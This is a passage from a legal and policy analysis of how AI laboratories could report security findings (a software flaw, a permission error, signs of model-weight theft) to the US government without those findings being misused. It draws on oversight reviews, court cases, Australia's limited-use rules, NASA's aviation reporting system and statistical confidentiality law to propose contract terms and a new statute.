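The Government Accountability Office (GAO) was no more thorough. Its *Cybersecurity* (July 2025) concluded that policies and actions under the Act had "positively contributed" to information sharing. That review drew on the inspectors' reports and GAO's earlier work. In 2018, GAO had examined the government's rules for removing personal information from indicators, as the Act required, and in 2023 it confirmed that the seven agencies had developed the required policies. These reviews help show whether agencies protect privacy, but they did not test whether an agency had used a company's finding to break into a network.

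The published reviews probably would not have detected offensive use. The inspectors mostly spoke to the staff who share indicators and defend networks, and those staff might not know what the agency's hackers were doing. An auditor looking for offensive use would start with the flaws that the hackers exploit and ask where the agency learned about each one. The inspectors may have done this in secret, since they sent Congress a separate classified report in 2019, but a laboratory has no way to confirm that and so cannot rely on it.

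### Google and the NSA

A laboratory could try to investigate a breach itself, but a case about Google shows that it might learn little. In January 2010, Google announced that hackers in China had attacked its systems. The Washington Post reported that the company was arranging for the NSA to help it analyse the attack. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, asked the NSA under the Freedom of Information Act for records of any agreement with Google, and of communications about the security of Gmail and Google's other online services.

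The NSA refused to confirm or deny that it had any such records, a reply lawyers call a *Glomar response*. EPIC sued, arguing that the agency should at least search its files and decide which records it could release.

In *EPIC v. NSA* (2012), a federal appeals court ruled for the agency and did not require it to search its files. The court relied on a 1959 law that lets the NSA withhold information about its activities. It reasoned that if the NSA admitted to having such records, outsiders might learn whether it had investigated the attack, considered it a danger to government systems, or responded to it.

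EPIC also argued that unsolicited messages from Google were not NSA activities. The court replied that companies might hesitate to contact the agency if anyone could find out that they had. A laboratory that reports a weakness would probably share that concern, but the same secrecy would stop it from learning what the agency did with its report.

The case was about public access to records, not misuse, and nothing in it showed that the NSA had exploited information from Google. Unlike EPIC, a laboratory would know what it had sent. But it would still need to find out who read the finding and whether anyone used it offensively, and the NSA could refuse to confirm or deny that records of such an operation exist.

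### Tracing an attack back to a finding

Suppose the NSA does use finding A against the foreign ministry. For the laboratory to find out, several things would have to happen:

1. The ministry notices the intrusion.
2. Its investigators work out which flaw the intruders used.
3. They identify the intruders as American, although skilled intruders hide their origin and may use other people's servers.
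4. The ministry publishes this or tells the laboratory, although it may prefer to keep the intruders unaware that it has noticed them.
5. Someone shows that the NSA learned of the flaw from the laboratory's report.

The last step is the hardest because different people often find the same flaw independently. In 2014, a Google engineer and a team at the Finnish security company Codenomicon separately discovered Heartbleed, a serious flaw in software that encrypts internet traffic. Bloomberg then reported, citing two unnamed people, that the NSA had known about Heartbleed for at least two years and used it to gather intelligence. The government denied this. Security experts around the world studied the flaw, but outsiders still cannot tell who was right.

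The timing of an attack could suggest a breach. In 2017, RAND Corporation researchers studied about 200 software flaws and estimated that outsiders would discover and disclose about 5.7 percent of a secret collection within a year. At that rate, it would look suspicious if an attack used finding A three weeks after the laboratory reported it. But the estimate leaves out discoveries that agencies keep secret, and it predates AI systems that find flaws in large numbers. The NSA could also have known about the flaw for years.

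It would not help much for a laboratory to give each reader a slightly different version of the report so that a leaked copy reveals its source. Under the 2015 Act the government distributes the same indicator to all seven bodies, and an attack that exploits the flaw need not contain any of the report's wording.

Proof of a breach would most likely come from an insider. Section 1507(b) of the U.S. Code preserves legal protections for whistleblowers, and the PCII statute contains a narrower provision for information that an agency obtained independently. But the law generally protects intelligence employees when they report wrongdoing to an inspector general, certain senior officials or Congress's intelligence committees, not when they give classified information to a company. A laboratory might therefore not learn of a breach even if an employee reported it properly.

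Misuse of findings B and C is easier to notice because regulators and prosecutors eventually have to act publicly. If the FTC demanded the exact access settings in finding B a few weeks after the laboratory reported them to CISA, the laboratory would have good reason to ask how the FTC knew about them, and in a lawsuit it could ask the court to make the FTC answer. Prosecutors must show a defendant much of their evidence before trial. The laboratory should therefore keep an exact copy of everything it shares with the government, with the date and recipient, so that it can compare these records with any later demand or criminal charge.

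## Stronger terms a laboratory could ask for

A laboratory that finds the protections of the 2015 Act and PCII too weak can ask an agency for a contract, hand over less detail, or press Congress for a better law. It has some bargaining power, because an agency that wants a voluntary report may have to accept conditions. Under section 1507 of the U.S. Code, nothing in the 2015 Act permits an agency to demand information from a company or to make a federal contract depend on whether the company shares indicators. The Act also creates no liability for companies that decline to take part.

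### A "defensive purposes only" clause

The government has already written suitable wording for a contract. CISA (2020) issued Binding Operational Directive 20-01, which requires civilian agencies to publish a policy on how outsiders can report flaws in the agencies' internet-facing systems. Federal law requires agencies to comply with such directives.

CISA's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Template* lets agencies copy its promise that reports "will be used for defensive purposes only — to mitigate or remediate vulnerabilities". If a newly discovered flaw affects every user of a product, the agency may pass the report to CISA, which coordinates disclosure, but will not pass on the researcher's name without permission. According to a summary of the draft directive in Security Magazine, reports would not go to the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, so no board would consider keeping a reported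 flaw secret for use in spying.

The directive does not protect findings A, B or C, because it concerns flaws in the government's systems and does not bind the military, including the NSA. Agencies can also change the template. But CISA would find it hard to call the promise unworkable after recommending it to the rest of the civilian government.

A laboratory should copy both halves of the promise, because "defensive" alone is vague. Cyber Command's doctrine of "defend forward", for example, includes entering foreign networks to disrupt attackers before they strike. The second half, mitigating or remediating a vulnerability, is much narrower. It would not normally let officials use finding A, the unpatched flaw, to break into a server from which criminals attack hospitals, though the 2015 Act probably allows that. It would also exclude prosecutions, so for finding C, the suspicious logs,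 the laboratory would need to add a term allowing officials to trace the weights and prosecute whoever took them.

A contract for finding A could provide that:

- Officials may use the finding, and anything they derive from it, only to repair the flaw or help people protect their own systems.
- Nobody may use it to enter a system without the owner's permission, including for intelligence, military or law enforcement purposes.
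- The agency may tell the software's maker, but may give the technical details only to named officials who have agreed to the same terms.
- The agency will record who reads the finding and show the laboratory that record on request.
- These duties continue if the 2015 Act expires or the agency is reorganised.
- The government owes the laboratory a fixed sum for each breach.

### Who could sign for the whole government

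Before it shares anything, a laboratory should ask for written proof that the person signing for the government has authority to do so. An official can bind the government only within the official's authority, and a company that misjudges that authority normally bears the loss. In *Demodulation, Inc. v. United States*, a company that accused the government of disclosing its proprietary information had to argue that the two people who signed its confidentiality agreements had authority to bind the government.

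CISA's director can commit CISA to terms, but probably cannot commit the NSA. The head of each of the seven bodies that receive indicators could sign the terms, though that might take months, or CISA could promise not to pass the finding to anyone whose agency has not signed. The President could also order the whole executive branch to follow the terms, but a later President could withdraw the order.

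A government promise not to pass on the finding might conflict with the 2015 Act's rules on distribution. The laboratory can argue that the contract prevails because section 1507(g) preserves it. A government lawyer could reply that the section protects valid contracts but does not let an official waive a statutory duty. The laboratory could avoid this dispute by sharing the finding outside the Act, under the contract and as PCII, but it would lose the Act's protection from lawsuits over sharing the finding.

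If the contract is with CAISI, every agency that lends it evaluators should also accept the terms.

### What a court would award

Companies have sued the government for breaking promises of this kind and won. Spectrum Sciences and Software had a cooperative research and development agreement with the Air Force to work on a conveyor for assembling munitions. In *Spectrum Sciences and Software, Inc. v. The United States* (2008), the U.S. Court of Federal Claims held that the Air Force had repeatedly breached the agreement by releasing the company's proprietary information to people who had no right to it. According to slides from the Department of Energy, the Air Force had put the information in a request for proposals that it sent to Spectrum's competitors, one of which won the contract.

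*Court of Federal Claims Details How to Compute Damages for Misappropriation* (2011) reports that the court awarded Spectrum $1.2 million. Spectrum's expert had put the loss at about four times the government's figure. The breach occurred in 2003 and the court did not rule on damages until 2011, so a laboratory in the same position would get its money long after attackers had lost interest in the flaw.

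An agreement can support a claim even if neither side pays the other. In 2010 the same court rejected the government's argument that it could neither hear a case about a no-cost research agreement nor award damages, according to Crowell & Moring's *Damages Available For Government Breach of CRADA* (2010). So a laboratory that shares findings for free would not lose its case for that reason alone.

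Proving a loss is harder. In *Research, Analysis & Development, Inc. v. The United States*, the court found that the government had made an implied promise of secrecy and was liable for publishing a summary of technology that a company had described in an unsolicited proposal. But the company failed to prove that the publication had caused it any loss.

A laboratory might have the same difficulty if the NSA used finding A against a foreign ministry. The flaw is in another company's software, so the laboratory could not claim that it had lost an asset. It might lose foreign customers if they learned of the operation, but it would have to show that this was why they left. A fixed sum for each breach would help, provided it is a reasonable estimate of the harm, because courts do not enforce penalties even when the contract calls them damages.

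Even then, the government could refuse to produce evidence about the operation by claiming that the evidence is a state secret. In *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011), a contract dispute over a stealth aircraft, the Supreme Court held that when secrecy prevents judges from deciding such a case, they should generally leave both sides where they were when the suit began. The Court of Federal Claims awards money and seldom orders an agency to stop doing something. The money usually comes from a general Treasury fund, so the agency that broke its promise may lose little.

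A contract is therefore most useful before anything goes wrong. An analyst might cite the 2015 Act's intelligence exception to justify entering someone's system, but would have more trouble justifying it if a signed contract prohibited it.

### Telling the government less

If a laboratory withholds details from a report, it does not have to trust officials with them, but the government learns less from the report and can verify less of it.

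The simplest way to withhold something dangerous is to fix it before reporting it. This suits finding B, the permission error, because the laboratory can correct its own settings in an afternoon, and after that nobody can use the error against it. But officials cannot check how serious the error was unless the laboratory keeps a copy of the old settings, and other laboratories with the same mistake get their warning later.

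Waiting does more harm with the other two findings. Only the software's maker can patch the flaw in finding A, and criminals may already be exploiting it. Delay is worst for finding C, because logs at other companies may expire and a thief has more time to move or sell the weights.

The laboratory could instead share a summary, for example that testers who started with an ordinary employee's account reached the weights in two days, and that the laboratory has since closed the route. Such a summary would help an official judge whether AI laboratories are secure, and would be of little use to a spy. But it would not give CISA enough detail to warn other laboratories about the particular mistake. A pass-or-fail result is even less informative, because one testing firm might fail a laboratory for a weakness that another considers minor.

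Summaries also have a legal drawback. A bare result such as "fail" does not describe or identify a vulnerability, so the 2015 Act might let the FTC use it even though the FTC could not use the full finding. PCII protection suits summaries better than the Act does.

Officials could also visit the laboratory and read the report there without taking a copy. An agency cannot leak or forward a document it does not have, and the Freedom of Information Act normally covers only records that an agency has obtained. The arrangement works well for finding C, because nobody can memorise months of logs, but badly for finding A, because an expert could remember the flaw from a single sentence. CISA's analysts also could not test the flaw on their own machines or consult a colleague who had stayed in Washington. Notes that officials make at work may be government records, so the two sides should agree on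 note-taking in advance.

Finally, a private assessor could examine the laboratory and tell the government only whether it met an agreed standard. The external auditors that six companies have agreed to hire by the end of 2026 could do this if their instructions covered theft of model weights. But a firm that the laboratory pays has a reason to be lenient, and officials who never see the evidence cannot tell whether the laboratory passed because it was secure or because the assessor was lenient. The government could reduce this problem by choosing the firm or by having a second firm repeat some of the tests. A subpoena could also reach the assessor's working papers. A contract can require the firm to return or destroy them on a routine schedule, but destroying them to obstruct an investigation could be a crime.

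A laboratory can combine these methods. For finding A, it could give the maker everything at once and tell CISA which product is affected and how serious the flaw is, but withhold the technical details from CISA until a patch is ready. CISA could then prepare a warning, but it could not confirm the flaw for itself or tell users exactly how to block an attack.

### Australia's "limited use" rules

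The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the agency that companies call after a cyberattack, also collects foreign signals intelligence and conducts offensive cyber operations, according to its *ASD's role in cyber security* (2024). The government worried that companies were telling ASD less than they used to. Parliament of Australia's *Intelligence Services and Other Legislation Amendment (Cyber Security) Bill 2024*, a committee's review of the proposed remedy, quotes the government's warning that this was "a significant risk" to national cyber security.

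The remedy became law in November 2024 as Parliament of Australia's *Intelligence Services and Other Legislation Amendment (Cyber Security) Act 2024* (2024). In several ways it protects companies better than the American laws do. It covers vulnerabilities that staff of the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) discover with a company's consent, whereas the 2015 Act probably does not cover what federal testers find for themselves. Officials may not pass on the information to help a civil or regulatory case against the company that supplied it. They may use it to investigate that company for a crime, but prosecutors generally cannot use it as evidence against the company. Courts cannot compel ASD's staff to testify about it, except at a coroner's inquiry. ASD tells companies that the protection does not expire.

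But the "limited use" rules barely restrict intelligence work. Section 41BB restricts what ASD may pass to outsiders, not what its own staff do with the information. It also lets ASD pass the information on to carry out any of its own functions, or those of other intelligence agencies, including the foreign intelligence service. An ASD officer who used finding A to read a foreign ministry's email would apparently not break these rules, as long as other Australian law allowed the operation.

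The rules also exclude information about a company once someone has removed the details that identify it. This exclusion makes sense if the company is worried about embarrassment or regulators. But removing those details doesn't help a laboratory worried about offensive use, because someone can exploit the flaw in finding A just as well without knowing the laboratory's name.

The Cyber Security Act 2024 (Parliament of Australia, 2024) created a parallel system for the National Cyber Security Coordinator, an official who leads the government's response to major incidents. The coordinator has no spying role, but the permitted purposes in section 10 include "the performance of the functions of an intelligence agency", and section 8 lists ASD as one such agency. Before the bill passed, a parliamentary committee asked for the limits on the coordinator to be "more clearly expressed", according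 to iTnews' *Cyber security bill recommended for 'urgent' parliamentary approval*.

The Department of Home Affairs' *Limited Use for the National Cyber Security Coordinator* says the rules are meant to let companies share information without fear that regulators or police will use it in proceedings against them. It warns that the rules are "not a 'safe harbour'", because regulators can still use their own powers to request the same facts. These rules would help a laboratory somewhat with finding B but hardly at all with finding A.

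### Aviation reports that go to NASA

In December 1974, the crew of an airliner approaching Dulles Airport near Washington misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly survived. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines. AI laboratories face a similar problem in Finding B, because one laboratory's permission error may also exist at its competitors.

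The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted pilots to report such mistakes, but it also punishes pilots who break its rules. The FAA recognised that pilots would not trust a reporting system it ran itself, according to NASA's *ASRS*, an account of the Aviation Safety Reporting System. It therefore asked NASA, a research agency with no power to punish anyone, to receive the reports. The system opened in April 1976 with FAA funding. Legislation named NASA as the recipient rather than an unspecified third party, which helped build trust, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots.

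FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes how the system works:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else sends NASA a report with a detachable strip that identifies the sender.
2. NASA checks whether the report concerns a crime or an accident. It refers crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board and the FAA, without removing names.
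3. For all other reports, NASA stamps the strip and returns it as a receipt, without keeping a copy.
4. NASA removes details that could identify anyone involved, then shares the safety lesson.

The FAA promises not to seek the reports, and a regulation prohibits it from using them in enforcement cases, except for crimes and accidents. To reward reporting, the FAA also will not fine a pilot or suspend the pilot's certificate for a violation it learns of in some other way, provided that the violation was inadvertent, the pilot reported it to NASA within 10 days and the pilot has a clean record for the previous five years. Accidents, crimes and cases that reveal a lack of competence do not qualify.

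By April 2026 the system had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 safety alerts, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). The FAA wrote in 2021 that nobody had breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management. The FAA sponsors the programme and so has reason to praise it, but pilots have kept sending reports for 50 years, and they would probably have stopped if the FAA had started using their reports. The programme still depends on the government's goodwill. Some people feared cuts when officials reviewed it in 2025, though the review was reportedly routine (Wiles, *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*).

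The system would not transfer easily to AI laboratories. NASA protects pilots by hiding who they are among thousands of others, but only a few companies build the largest models, so an engineer at one of them might guess which laboratory had made the mistake in finding B. NASA also publishes what happened and conceals only who reported it, but for finding A, the description of the flaw is the dangerous part. Finding C describes a possible crime, so under NASA's rules it would go directly to prosecutors with the names attached.

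The choice of who receives the reports is the useful part for a laboratory. The FAA's enforcement staff never receive them, so pilots do not have to monitor those staff.

### Statistics and the threat of prison

Government statisticians have a similar problem, because they need companies to report their sales and costs honestly, but tax collectors and prosecutors would like to read the answers. Congress addressed this in a 2002 law, which it re-enacted in 2019 and which is now among the U.S. Code's *Confidential Information Protection* provisions. If an agency collects information under a pledge of confidentiality and exclusively for statistical purposes, its staff may use it only for those purposes. They may not disclose it in identifiable form for any other purpose without the supplier's informed consent.

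An official who wilfully discloses protected information to someone not entitled to it commits a felony punishable by up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $250,000, or both. The law also covers outside "agents", which the U.S. Code (2022) defines to include researchers and contractors who do statistical work under an agency's supervision. The penalty is much heavier than the one for leaking PCII but, like that penalty, it applies only to disclosure, not to secret misuse.

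Statisticians learned that a promise of confidentiality needs a law behind it. In 1910 President Taft proclaimed that nobody could be harmed by answering the census. According to *Federal Statistical Confidentiality and Business Data* (Anderson and Seltzer, 2005), officials used the answers during the First World War to find and prosecute men who had avoided the draft. Around 1990 the Justice Department asked the government's energy statistics agency for individual oil companies' data for a price-fixing investigation. The agency refused, and the investigation closed without the data. But in March 1991 the department decided that the law required the statistics agency to give such data to any federal agency that wanted it for official use, including law enforcement.

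Anderson and Seltzer also describe a dispute over the copies of census forms that companies keep. The FTC demanded the St. Regis Paper Company's copies, and the Supreme Court ruled against the company in 1961. Congress overturned the result the next year by protecting companies' copies too. AI laboratories have no such protection for the assessments in their own files.

Rules that allow only statistical uses would be too restrictive for most findings. An agency could publish that three of five laboratories had failed a test, but it could not warn a particular laboratory's customers or help that laboratory find a thief.

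| | Australia's rules for ASD | Aviation reports | Federal statistics law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | A signals intelligence agency | NASA, which has no enforcement role | Agencies collecting statistics |
| Permitted uses | Cyber defence, intelligence and criminal investigation, among others | Aviation safety | Statistics only |
| Crimes by the supplier | Officials may investigate, but the information is generally inadmissible | NASA refers them, with names | No identifiable disclosure without consent |
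| Penalty for misuse | Civil penalty for some outside recipients; general criminal law for officials | None in the FAA's guidance | Up to five years in prison for wilful disclosure |

### A statute for AI laboratory assessments

The aviation and statistical systems both give the information to people whose own work does not tempt them to use it against the supplier, and both define a narrow purpose. Only the statistics law adds a serious penalty. A statute for assessments of AI laboratories could combine these features and close some of the gaps in the 2015 Act and PCII:

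1. **Coverage.** The statute protects any finding about the security of an AI laboratory, whether the laboratory, a private firm or a government tester discovered it. The technical details stay protected after someone removes the laboratory's name.
2. **Recipient.** Findings go to one office, named in the statute, that has no power to regulate, prosecute or spy. The White House cannot move it or give it another mission without a new law.
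3. **Purpose.** The office may use a finding to repair a weakness, warn others who may have it, and stop or reverse a theft of weights. Nobody may use a finding to enter a system without the owner's permission, except to recover stolen weights or stop the attack that the finding describes. No general exception for intelligence or military activities overrides this ban.
4. **Crimes and attacks.** If a finding shows a crime or a foreign attack, the office may give investigators the details they need for that case. It records what it gave them and why, and tells the laboratory unless a judge allows a delay.
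5. **Duration.** The limits last for as long as the government holds the information, with no expiry date.
6. **Inspection.** An inspector outside the intelligence agencies may compare the findings with the flaws that those agencies exploit, and publishes the number of violations every year.
7. **Consequences.** Officials who knowingly misuse a finding face prison, as do those who disclose one. The laboratory can sue for a fixed minimum sum, the time limit starts when it learns of the breach, and courts exclude evidence that prosecutors or regulators obtained through misuse.

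NIST could suit the office because it does research and has no enforcement role, but Congress would need to separate the office from the work that NIST's CAISI does with defence and intelligence agencies.

### The government's objections

Officials would object first to any rule that kept them from acting on a crime or a foreign attack. Suppose the logs in finding C show that a foreign intelligence service is copying model weights at that moment. An office that kept this from the FBI would be protecting the thief. The fourth element therefore makes an exception for such cases. NASA's experience supports this, and its account of the aviation system concludes that voluntary systems usually have to exclude crimes. The exception would weaken protection more here than in aviation, because few pilots' mistakes are crimes, while a laboratory's most serious findings may well involve one. The limit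 to "that case" is therefore important, because without it the government could use a report of one foreign attack to justify years of unrelated spying on the country responsible.

The government's case against the ban is strongest when an adversary uses the flawed software. If a hostile army ran its air defences on the software in finding A, the NSA might use the flaw to save American lives, and it would seem perverse for a company's contract or a reporting law to prevent this. A supporter of the ban could reply that the NSA loses nothing, because a cautious laboratory would not have reported the flaw without the promise. That reply fails if the laboratory would have reported the flaw anyway.

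A better reply is that the flaw also endangers thousands of organisations that the government is supposed to protect. Patching it is the quickest way to protect them, and ends its value for spying on anyone who installs the patch. If agencies exploit volunteered flaws before they are patched, companies that find other flaws may not report them. Congress could still let the President personally approve an exception to prevent a specific threat of death, with notice to the intelligence committees. A general exception for flaws of great intelligence value would defeat the ban, because those are the flaws agencies most want to use.

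Intelligence agencies might also worry about losing the use of flaws they discover themselves. If the NSA found the flaw described in finding A a month before the laboratory reported it, the statute should not force the agency to stop using it. A record dated before the report could prove the earlier discovery. It is harder to prove that a discovery made after the report was independent, because an analyst who has heard which product is affected could point an AI system at that product and find the flaw within days. The safest solution is to keep the laboratory's findings away from the agency's operational staff altogether, which would also protect them from false accusations of using the report.

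But the NSA has expertise that a small new office would lack. The office could borrow specialists and bind them by oath, much as the statistics law binds outside agents. They would still know about finding A when they returned to the NSA, so the office might have to keep them away from offensive work until most users had installed a patch. Some specialists would refuse to join the office on those terms.

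Regulators would have a different objection, that laboratories would use the office to hide negligence. Australia addresses this by leaving regulators free to gather the same facts with their own powers, and the American statute should do the same. The statute could protect the laboratory's copy of a report written for the office, as Congress protected companies' copies of their census forms. But if it also protected every assessment the laboratory had commissioned for itself, the FTC could no longer use those documents to prove that executives knew about finding B when they told customers the weights were secure.
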